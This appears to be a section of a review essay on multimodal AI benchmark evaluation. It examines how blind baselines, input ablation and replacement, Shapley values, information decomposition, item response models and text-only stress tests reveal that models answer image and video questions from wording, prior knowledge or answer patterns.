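Evaluators can run the blind baseline in reverse by keeping the image and removing the question. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* for PoVisLE, an image-based test of Polish culture and language. They gave credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the right answer in every rotation of the options, so random guessing scores 0.4%.

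| Multiple-choice accuracy | Everything | No question | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking mode) | 65.9% | 56.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 47.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 53.0% | 4.4% |

Without the question, these models kept between three quarters and seven eighths of their scores. The designers had tried to prevent this while building the test. They gave 11 models the image and options without the question, and reviewed any question that the models got right more than about 60% of the time. They then wrote more plausible wrong answers, added options or made the question open-ended. On open-ended questions, accuracy without the question was zero, as expected.

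Models keep most of their multiple-choice score on PoVisLE without the Polish question. Kołos and colleagues suggest that the models match the picture to the most compatible option. This isn't a modality shortcut, because the models have to look at the picture to do well, but it is a problem for the claim that PoVisLE tests how well models interpret Polish in combination with an image.

The same thing happens with video. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, tested models on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a five-option test about first-person videos. LLaVA-Video scored 72% with all inputs, 46% without the video and 76% without the question. The four-point rise is only two questions, so it is probably noise, but removing the question didn't lower the score.

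### Probes of "unanswerable question" tests

A probe, a small classifier trained on part of an item, can find clues that prompting misses. *From Knowing to Abstaining* applied probes to tests of whether models notice that a picture doesn't contain the answer to a question. This should require comparing the picture with the question, so neither alone should be enough to predict which questions are unanswerable.

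The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question text or the image, without changing the model's weights, and recorded its internal state just before it would have begun its answer. They trained a probe to predict from that state whether the question was answerable, and tested it on held-out items.

| Test | Text only: average | Text only: best subclass | Image only: average | Image only: best subclass |
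|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 58.1% |
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 99.8% | 54.4% | 74.7% |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 77.9% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 50.0% | 47.6% | 48.8% |

In MM-UPD, the wording reveals almost all the answers. The near-perfect image-only result on TUBench comes from the masked tables mentioned earlier, because the probe could spot their blank cells without the question.

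A probe shows that a clue exists, not that a model would use it when prompted. The researchers created VAD-R themselves, and its low text-only score comes partly from how they selected the questions. They used a similar probe, on the same model's text representations, to discard questions with predictable answers, which left 8,357 of 30,386 before further checks. A probe of a different model might still find clues that this filter missed.

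### Replacing an input instead of removing it

Removing an image takes away its content, but it also leaves the prompt without any image. An evaluator can separate these effects by supplying the wrong image instead.

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) did this with 200 sentences containing a phrase that can be literal or figurative, such as (to invent one) "she spilled the beans". Thirteen models labeled each sentence after being told to ignore any image. A picture of the correct sense changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the opposite sense changed 19.4%. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the sense shown. The models were mostly reacting to the presence of a picture rather than its content. Comparing only "image" with "no image" might have led an experimenter to conclude that the content was swaying them.

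Replacement can also change the correct answer, as it did when Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote their premises. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) edited images to replace the object a question asked about with a different one, so that the correct answer became "no". The six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. Benchmark designers can build in this check by pairing each image with an altered one. Evaluators of video and audio use similar checks, such as shuffling frames or cutting clips into fragments.

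### Driving questions with a black screen

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, degraded the images in a set of driving questions in 15 ways, including fog, motion blur and camera failure. On questions about how the car should behave, people's average score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. This could mean that GPT-4o handles degraded images well, or that it made little use of the images even when they were clear.

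In one ablation, researchers replaced the images with completely black ones. On three-option questions about the movement of nearby objects, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, while Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. People scored 93.3% with clean images. Qwen's 23.5% is below the 33% expected from guessing, so the black images probably did more than remove information. They may have caused refusals or pushed the model towards particular answers.

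Even when GPT-4o couldn't see the scene, it could use clues in the text. The questions say which camera an object appears in and where it is in the frame, and a car straight ahead is usually going ahead. In the original driving dataset, 78.6% of the answers about the movement of the car carrying the cameras were "Going Straight". Xie and colleagues balanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "Going ahead" under every kind of corruption.

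Their selection of questions may have inflated GPT-4o's blind score. They favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, to ensure that a single frame contained enough evidence, but this would also have kept questions it could guess. Equal totals don't show that the model answered the same questions correctly both times, so a question-by-question comparison would be more informative.

### Dividing the credit: Shapley values

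Accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes. *Seeing without Looking* points out that a model's internal support for the right answer can weaken a lot while its answer stays the same. Attribution methods instead use the model's scores for each answer and assign each input a share of the credit.

A popular method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a reward among cooperating players. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the score rises when input $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise:

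$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{P}\big[r(P_i \cup \{i\}) - r(P_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $P$ is an ordering of the inputs, $P_i$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that ordering, and $r$ is the score with a given set of inputs. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 25% with neither the image nor the question, 35% with only the question, 45% with only the image and 95% with both. The image adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 40 points. The question's Shapley value is 30 points, and the two values add up to the full 70-point rise.

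Shapley values for whole inputs cannot distinguish a question that needs both inputs from one that either input is enough to answer. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is 25% with neither input and 95% with both. If the question needs both, the probability with only one input might still be 25%. If either is enough, it might be 95%. In both cases, each input gets a Shapley value of 35 points.

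Pollard and Wray calculated Shapley values for six video models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. They treated each frame and word as a player, blanked out those left out of a given combination, and approximated the average over all combinations using 5,000 per question. For LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, the answer options accounted for 70% of the total contribution, and the video and the question for 15% each. For VideoLLaMA3, the video's share was 30%. But averaged per element, frames got only 14%, against 40% for question words and 46% for words in the options.

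They conclude that models underuse video, which may be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. A model that must reply with the letter of an option will depend heavily on the options, whatever else it uses. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so removing one of VideoLLaMA3's 180 frames should hardly matter, whereas removing the whole video lowered the same model's EgoSchema score by 26 points. The shares also depend on the format of the test. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong options, the options' contribution fell and those of the video and question rose.

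A high share of the credit also doesn't mean that a model uses an input well. With the attribution method in *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), completely corrupting one input gives the other 100% of the credit by construction. The paper therefore treats this result as a sign that the method is sensitive to corruption, not as proof that its attributions are faithful.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

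Partial information decomposition is meant to separate the two cases that Shapley values do not distinguish. It splits the mutual information $I(V,T;Y)$, which measures how much knowing the image $V$ and text $T$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$, into four parts: redundant information $R$, which either input provides; unique information $U_V$ and $U_T$, which only the image or only the text provides; and synergistic information $S$, which requires both.

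$$I(V;Y) = R + U_V \qquad I(T;Y) = R + U_T \qquad I(V,T;Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S$$

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers need another definition. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses one that considers every joint distribution in which each input keeps its actual relationship with the answer. Synergy is the total information in the real distribution minus the total in the least informative of these distributions.

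They applied this to 26 models and four benchmarks, taking $Y$ to be the model's prediction, not the correct answer, so synergy measures how a model reaches its answers, right or wrong. Synergy was high on MMBench, a general visual test, and on POPE, which tests for hallucination by asking whether objects are present. It was lower on PMC-VQA, a medical test, and on Reefknot, another hallucination test, where the models relied more on information unique to the text.

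As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the images and measured the drop in accuracy. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy on MMBench (rank correlation 0.81) and POPE (0.74), but the relationship was weaker on Reefknot (0.46) and PMC-VQA (0.40). This gives the method some support, but the check isn't fully independent because the decomposition itself uses runs in which noise replaces the image or the text. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that the noise only approximates a missing input.

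### Item response models and SRCoD

Exam designers have long used item response theory to estimate how able test-takers are and how difficult questions are at the same time. In a common version, the probability that test-taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is ability, $b_j$ is difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability.

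Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, treated AI models as test-takers and had them answer questions in all four conditions of the grid. Their method, M3IRT, divides ability and difficulty into a base part, an image part, a text part and a cross-modal part that counts only when both inputs are present. They tested it by mixing the original questions with an equal number of bad ones, made by swapping images or text between questions. M3IRT could select a tenth of the questions on which 24 models ranked almost the same as on the full benchmark. Swapped questions are crude, though, and may be easier to filter out than a well-written question with a subtle clue.

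SRCoD, the method in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful*, builds on this. It first estimates how information about the correct answer is divided between a question's image and text, using a form of partial information decomposition for single items. It then fits an item response model to the answers of 14 AI models in the four conditions. The estimate serves as a starting point that the answers can override, and it gets little weight if it doesn't clearly favour one class.

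The fitted model gives the probability that a model of average ability answers correctly in each condition. For the chair question, these probabilities might be 25% with the options alone, 30% with the image, 35% with the question and 90% with both (invented figures). SRCoD scores the four classes as follows.

| Class | Calculation | Chair question |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Lower of image and question, minus options alone | 5 points |
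| Image-sufficient | Image, minus the higher of question and options alone | −5 points |
| Text-sufficient | Question, minus the higher of image and options alone | 5 points |
| Needs both | Both, minus the higher of image and question | 55 points |

The highest score gives the class, so the chair question needs both.

The researchers compared these classifications with human ones for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Five people answered each question with only the image and options, and five with only the question and options. An input counted as sufficient if at least three of the five people given it answered correctly. SRCoD matched the human label most often (61.3% of the time), compared with 55.8% for M3IRT, 41.5% for simple differences in accuracy, and 25% for random labels.

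Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels. Annotators agreed moderately: Fleiss' kappa was 0.56 with the image and 0.63 with the question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Guessing also matters, because if five people guess independently on a four-option question, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. That rises to half the time on two-option questions, which appear in ScienceQA, one of the three benchmarks.

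Human labels record which inputs people need to answer a question, but a benchmark designer may care about which inputs the tested model needs. The annotators could not look anything up, whereas a large model may know the answer to an obscure question without the picture, so a question that requires both inputs for people can be answerable from the text alone for the model.

### Where ablation can mislead

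Estimates from response-based methods depend on which models supply the answers. If none of the models can read molecular diagrams, for example, they will do badly with the image alone, and SRCoD may overestimate how much a chemistry question needs both inputs. Its classifications carry over to some new models. When the researchers classified the questions without any Qwen models and then tested the Qwen models on them, those models behaved as expected in every class. The same was true of the Ministral models. But a future model may still know enough to answer from text alone some questions that today's models can't.

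A more general objection is that a model trained on complete inputs may behave strangely when one is missing. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists several ways to represent the missing input, including a masking token, a stream of zeros and a learned "null" vector. As with blind baselines, the choice affects the result. When *Seeing without Looking* added an "unknown" option to its questions, the five models almost never chose it when there was no image, but two of them chose it about 80% of the time when the image had heavy visual noise.

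Evaluators can fill the gap with average values, noise or generated content to try to make it look more natural, but according to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), these replacements can introduce artefacts. Retraining the model on incomplete inputs is another option, but it is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it if the developer only offers access through an API.

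This objection applies more to low scores than to high ones. Unfamiliar inputs usually make a model do worse, so a low score without the image may exaggerate how much the question needs it. Unfamiliar inputs are a poor explanation for a high score, so ablation is better evidence that a question has a shortcut than that it doesn't. Text alone is also the least unusual of the incomplete inputs, since most multimodal models started out as language models. An image with four answer options and no question is much more unusual.

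A drop in accuracy when the whole image is blacked out shows that the model used the image, but evaluators have to alter particular parts to find out which ones it used. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) studied images that contradict what a model expects, and found that degrading the contradictory object could change the model's answer, while degrading an equal area elsewhere did not. This is good evidence that the model used the right part of the image. In *Which Modality Decides?*, removing a hospital marker that the researchers had planted changed a model's reading of a chest X-ray from abnormal to normal, which suggests that the model was relying on the marker instead of signs of disease.

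## Image questions answered without the image

A model that answers an image question correctly without the image may already know the answer. Many questions about a diagram of the heart, for example, can be answered from general knowledge of the heart. The model may also have picked up a pattern that the test's makers left in the text. Its score without images combines both sources with lucky guesses and leaked answers, so it takes further experiments to tell how much each contributes.

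### Four frontier models on six benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro the questions from six benchmarks in mirage mode, meaning without the images and without telling the models they were missing. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover general or academic subjects, while VQA-Rad tests radiology, MicroVQA tests microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM is a medical exam. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the scores they got with images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests near the top.

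Asadi and colleagues give two reasons for the medical results. Expert-level questions about medical images are hard to write, and medicine depends heavily on statistics, so a model that knows which diseases are common can guess well. Some of the medical lead may be due to chance, though, because VQA-Rad consists of yes/no questions.

The team also lists how many questions three of the models answered correctly without the image on three of the benchmarks. The table shows those counts as percentages beside the full scores.

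| Blind score / full score (retention ratio) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8 / 61.5 (0.71) | 44.9 / 63.5 (0.71) | 32.1 / 68.8 (0.47) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9 / 65.5 (0.67) | 49.2 / 65.9 (0.75) | 37.9 / 77.8 (0.49) |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9 / 76.0 (0.63) | 49.6 / 68.0 (0.73) | 44.6 / 81.0 (0.55) |

Medical benchmarks have no lead here, since each benchmark's average ratio is about 0.63. Gemini 3 Pro has the best full score on every benchmark and the worst blind score, so a model that does better with images does not necessarily guess better without them. Two of its ratios are below one half, which contradicts the team's statement that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy added by images in every pairing. The counts may come from a separate run, and a small difference in prompts could explain the mismatch, because Gemini 3 Pro did better blind when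 the prompt named the benchmark.

The MMMU-Pro row is the most surprising. MMMU-Pro leaves out the questions from an older test, MMMU, that text-only models could answer, and it raises the number of options to as many as ten. Newer models still get nearly half of the questions right without the images. They may know more than the models used for the filtering, or they may have seen the questions in training, because the test is public.

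### Knowledge the model already has

Before building MMGist, Yuan and colleagues tested five of the cheaper models on the market, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 18 widely used image benchmarks without showing them the images. The benchmarks had 23,250 questions in total, and each model answered every question eight times. Average accuracy was highest on AI2D, a set of four-option questions about school science diagrams, at 66.7%. If the models either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew about 56% of the answers. On MMMU, which draws on university subjects, they averaged 51.2%.

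The audit flagged a question as answerable from text if the average accuracy on it was above 50%, or above 80% for a yes/no question. It flagged 9,465 questions, 40.7% of the total. Some of those are probably flukes. If each of the five models picked its own arbitrary answer to a four-option question and gave it every time, at least three of them would be right about 10% of the time. But frontier models know more than cheap ones and would probably get more of the questions right from text alone.

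If knowledge explains these scores, larger language models should do better blind, because they remember more. Brown and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, an open model available with language models of three sizes. On MMMU, the blind score rose with size, and a larger language model added more points than the images did. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about filmed rooms, blind scores stayed flat as the language model grew, and the gains came from vision. This fits the idea that knowledge helps on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench. But a larger model would also remember more leaked answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of general knowledge from that of leaks.

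### A Vietnamese exam with the figures removed

In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) checked more closely whether the text gave away the answers. They collected 2,548 Vietnamese multiple-choice questions with figures, from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. OpenAI's o3 judged whether the text alone determined each answer, and people checked its judgements. The text was enough for only 185 questions (7%). But without the figures, five commercial models still averaged 51.5%, compared with 72.7% with the figures and 25.9% for random guessing. After correction for chance, the models' score without the figures was 55% of their score with them.

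The two results are compatible because a model can pick the right option when the text makes it look more likely than the others, even if the text doesn't determine the answer. Someone who knows chemistry can often rule out two options for a question about a graph they haven't seen. All five models were right without the figure on the same 497 questions, nearly a fifth of the test. Five models guessing independently at random would all be right on about three.

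The researchers then sorted two models' blind answers by how each model seemed to have reached them. A language model helped with the sorting, and people verified the results.

| How the model seemed to answer | Claude Sonnet 4: share of answers | Accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro: share of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge or ruling out options | 63.1% | 52.3% | 77.8% | 67.7% |
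| Random guess | 29.1% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 25.2% |
| Said it remembered the question | 0% | n/a | 9.9% | 54.2% |
| Question did not need the figure | 7.3% | 77.8% | 7.3% | 94.1% |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the blind scores reflect ordinary test-taking skill rather than leaked answers. Gemini 3 Pro labeled 253 questions as remembered but got only about half of them right, and the researchers could match only 56 of them to the original exam papers. Removing those 56 questions changed the models' average score on the normal test by 0.06 points.

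This is good evidence against one kind of leak, in which the model writes that it has seen the question. But a model can also reproduce a memorised answer and write a plausible argument for it, and the sorting would count that as subject knowledge. Sonnet's "random" guesses were right on 36% of about 740 questions, too often for luck when chance is about 26%. Some of those guesses must have drawn on something, such as a clue in the options or an exam paper in the training data. Most of the blind score probably comes from knowledge and elimination, but the study doesn't set a firm upper limit on how much comes from leaks.

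When the models answered incorrectly with the figure available, about 42% of their wrong answers matched the answer the same model had given without it. Dang and colleagues interpret this as models sticking to a prior belief despite the evidence. But if a model gets a four-option question wrong both times, its answers would match a third of the time by chance, so the excess is modest.

### Medical images and the wrong options

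Before the Stanford study, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft stress-tested medical benchmarks in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). They removed the images from image questions published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and JAMA. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. Both sets include a short description of the patient, and a doctor can legitimately diagnose from a patient's history. These scores could therefore still be evidence of medical knowledge, but they are weak evidence that GPT-5 can read a scan.

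The team then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, nearly twice the 20% expected from guessing. Without the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about as well as GPT-5, while GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer.

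The questions contained so little information that the clue had to be in the options or the model's memory. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the wrong options with options from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's score without the images fell to 20%. Its score with the images rose to 90.9%, because the new options were unrelated to the picture and easy to rule out by looking at it.

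There are two good explanations for the blind result. One is that question writers often build the wrong options around the right one, so the right one has the most in common with the rest. If four of the options are skin infections and the fifth is a burn, the burn is probably wrong. Borrowing options from unrelated questions removes that clue. The other explanation is that GPT-5 had seen the questions in training. When the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", only the options identify it, so changing them would also stop the model from recognising it. In another of the team's tests, just shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's blind score by 5.7 points and o3's by 6.3, which hints that the models partly remembered which letter was correct. These are drops of 10 or 11 questions, though, and could be partly noise.

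The same study contains evidence that the models do use images. For 40 questions, the researchers swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they describe as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the new image should nearly always fail this test, as with Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, and GPT-5 gave the new correct answer about half the time.

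*Medical-Checklist* (2026) gives the model fewer textual clues. Its incorrect captions differ from the correct ones in a single medical term, so that a model has to check that term against the image. Four medical models that did very well on ordinary medical question-answering did much worse on this test, and the paper concludes that they may not correctly understand the images. A swapped term could still make a caption sound odd to someone who knows medicine, so this test also needs a baseline in which models answer without the image.

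### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to find patterns that an ordinary blind baseline misses. They train a text-only model on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest.

1. Shuffle the benchmark's questions and divide them into five equal groups, called folds. For VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions, each fold has 1,026.
2. Take a text-only language model (they used Qwen2-7B, a small open one) and train it on four of the folds. It sees each question, its options and the right answer, but never the image or video.
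3. Score the trained model on the fifth fold, which it has not seen. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that it assigns to the right option. For a numerical question, it gets partial credit for coming close.
4. Start again from the original model and hold out a different fold, until every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. The average is the held-out score.
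5. Score the original, untrained model on the same questions in the same way. This is the zero-shot score. The difference between the two is what the model learned from the patterns in the text.

The last step separates the two sources, because anything Qwen2-7B learned beforehand raises both scores and cancels out. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one high-end chip.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Held-out score after training | Difference |
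|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU (multiple-choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Programs generated many of the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, and the answers are badly skewed. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. Some CV-Bench questions are about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that mention them. In VSI-Bench's questions about the order in which objects appear, some objects tend to come early and others late.

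Brown and colleagues also tried a much simpler learner, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. They gave it hand-made features, such as how often an object had been the answer in the training folds. It scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench, against 34.0 for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. On questions about an object's size, nearly all of its predictions rested on the average size of that kind of object, which is close to right for objects that barely vary in size, such as dishwashers.

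Knowledge and patterns can overlap, as in the dishwasher example. A model could know how tall a dishwasher is from its general training or learn it from other questions in the test. Bookcases usually stand against walls, far from the camera, so the pattern in CV-Bench partly reflects how people furnish rooms. The stress test counts as a pattern whatever Qwen2-7B didn't already know, so the split between knowledge and patterns depends on the model used. A larger model that knew more would have less left to learn from the test.

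On MMMU, Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other folds, even though GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in training. This is probably right, and it is consistent with the effect of model size. But the difference of −0.7 becomes a gain of 5.4 points when right answers are counted instead of probabilities. Qwen2-7B also had only about 680 MMMU questions to learn from in each round, against more than 4,000 for VSI-Bench, and the researchers call a small gain a lower bound. Leaked answers would produce the same result as knowledge, since GPT-4o would have them and Qwen2-7B would not find them in the other folds.

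The comparison with MMStar, which was designed to require vision, shows why a blind baseline is not enough. Qwen2-7B's zero-shot scores are similar on the two tests, at 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, and both are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After training on the text, however, the model gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

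A model can learn a test's skews without training on any of its questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small video model, on them. Its score with the video rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without the video rose by 18.8, from 25.9 to 44.7, so almost all of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning was available without watching anything. Developers often generate training questions this way, so their models can pick up a test's skews unintentionally.

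The size of the gain also depends on details of the procedure. On CV-Bench, it varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs. Several questions can be about the same room, so a model may learn something about a room in one fold and use it in another. When the researchers kept all questions about a room in the same fold, the random forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, but the language model's gain shrank only from 17.9 to 17.0.

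### Chest X-rays without the X-rays

Asadi and colleagues extended the same idea by training a text-only model to pass ReXVQA, a radiology test with about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ReXVQA*, had reported that Google's medical model MedGemma scored 83.8% on a sample of 200 cases, against 77.3% for the best of three human readers. They presented this as the first time an AI had consistently beaten experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

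The Stanford team started with Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters. It came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions. The team trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, with every image removed, then tested it on the public test set of 40,826 questions and on a private set that ReXVQA's makers had held back. On the private set, it beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters. It also beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

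The way Pal and colleagues wrote the questions makes this less mysterious. They gave GPT-4o the written radiology report for each X-ray, had it turn the report into bullet points, and then had it write questions from the bullet points. GPT-4o never saw the X-rays. The researchers chose this method to stop it from misreading the images. But it meant that the right option came from a real report and the wrong ones from GPT-4o's imagination, and a model with 100,000 examples can learn to tell them apart. More than a third of the questions ask which finding is absent. Radiologists routinely note the absence of certain findings, such as fluid around the lungs, so a model could do well by learning which ones they usually mention. (This is a guess about the mechanism. Asadi and colleagues blame hidden textual cues and the benchmark's structure without identifying particular ones.)

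Pal and colleagues had radiologists review samples of the questions, and used automatic checks to ensure that each question called for interpretation and couldn't be answered from a general internet search. But both safeguards assessed questions one at a time. A reviewer who reads a hundred questions this way won't notice a pattern in the answers, because each question looks fine alone.

The result shows that a model can score higher than the doctors on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays. The test set is private, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. But its questions came from the same source and procedure as the training questions, so a model could still use patterns it learned in training.

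The comparison with people and frontier models favoured the text-only model, which had practised on 100,000 questions by the same writer as the test. The doctors had no such practice. They were probably Pal and colleagues' three readers, who were radiology residents (doctors still training in the specialty) and answered only 200 cases. The answer key also follows the original report, so a reader who looked at the X-ray and reasonably disagreed with the report lost the point. The text-only model could not lose points this way because it never saw the X-ray.

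The experiment doesn't show that MedGemma or the frontier models answered from the text. They could have used every X-ray and still scored lower than a model that had learned GPT-4o's habits. The experiment also doesn't show how much the images improve scores on ReXVQA. Measuring that would require training a multimodal model on the same questions and scoring it with and without the X-rays, much as Brown and colleagues did with videos of rooms.

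### Tests that hold up

Some image tests have far fewer questions that a model can answer without the image. In Yuan and colleagues' audit, ZeroBench, a collection of deliberately difficult visual puzzles, kept 96.0% of its questions after all three filters, so the text-only check flagged at most 4% of them. MMMU kept 15.7%, although two of the filters removed questions for other reasons, such as being too easy for current models.

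On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a 522-task benchmark from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, a retention ratio of 0.12. People scored 93.1% with the media. Without the media, the model passed only four tasks on all three attempts, and it scored 2.4% on the 288 still-image tasks and 11.7% on the 234 video tasks.

Its design helps explain the low blind score. Models write their own answers, so they have no options to compare or eliminate. A typical task asks whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or who in a meeting is paying the least attention, and a model can't answer that for a particular photo from general knowledge. The makers also banned questions that need specialist training. Three rounds of human review cut 3,466 draft tasks to 522, mostly because the answer was plainly visible in the picture or the reviewers disagreed about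 it. The makers did not need to delete the questions that a blind model got right.

The few blind successes are mostly on questions with two possible answers. One task asks whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The blind model said no, adding that the director was too far away, and passed. In another task, the question contains most of the answer. It asks what recent process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. The blind model suggested a flash flood and mentioned uprooted trees, which it could not have seen.

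The score of 6.6% may slightly overstate how much the test depends on the images, because the prompt for the blind run told the model not to guess if it lacked information. A prompt that demanded an answer would probably have produced more lucky guesses on the two-way questions, but it's hard to see how it could have closed a gap of 47 points.

A test of medicine or engineering can't fully copy this design, because it has to ask about things that well-trained models know, but it can at least make the answer depend on the particular image. The control on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is also zero-shot, and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions came close to passing a test of that kind. If most of the yes/no questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* had the answer "no", for example, a model trained on similar questions could exploit that. There is probably much less to learn from its 522 varied tasks,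 which were written by people rather than from templates, and running the Test-set Stress-Test would be an easy way to check.

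## Video questions answered from wording, subtitles and transcripts

Many video benchmarks supply dialogue as subtitles. To tell how much a model gets from the dialogue and how much from the questions, evaluators have to run the test with both the subtitles and the video removed.

### Three benchmarks with no video and no subtitles

Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models only the questions and answer options from three popular benchmarks. Video-MME covers general video, Video-MMMU covers professional videos on academic subjects, and MMVU asks college-level questions.

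| Accuracy without video or subtitles | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.4% | 37.8% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the questions need no video, but some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers must be lucky guesses. After the same correction for guessing as before, the share of questions it can answer without video is 44% on Video-MME, 57% on Video-MMMU and 54% on MMVU. The conclusion then holds for two of the three benchmarks and only for the strongest models, since the same calculation gives GPT-5 between 31% and 47%. Even so, these figures are far above the score of under 15% that the Video-MME paper reported for a question-only run, which was probably so low because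 the model refused to answer.

The language model GPT-OSS-20B takes only text, so its scores can't come from anything it learned from images. On Video-MME it did about as well without the videos as two older video models did with them, Video-LLaVA (39.9%) and Chat-UniVi-V1.5 (40.6%). A score of 40% on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model used the video.

General knowledge probably explains most of the blind success on Video-MMMU and MMVU, because a video adds little when a model's training has already covered the subject. Leaked answers may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of contamination from that of knowledge.

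### How the wording gives the answer away

The audit sorts the questions that a model answered blind into four types, with examples from the benchmarks and from training data.

- **Clues in the wording.** One question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the right option is that it becomes more colorful. Another has vague options such as "under a car" and one oddly precise one, about the back of a Spider-Man with four robotic arms. The precise option is correct.
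- **General knowledge.** A person climbing down a cliff relies on a rope for support. Asked which item is not in a makeup bag, a model can pick the sleep mask over the freckle pen, sponge and lip balm.
- **Elimination.** Someone pouring cooking oil could be pouring it into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter or into the wok, and only the wok makes sense.
- **Imagined video.** Asked what the cat in the video is doing, a model imagines a typical cat and answers that it is grooming itself.

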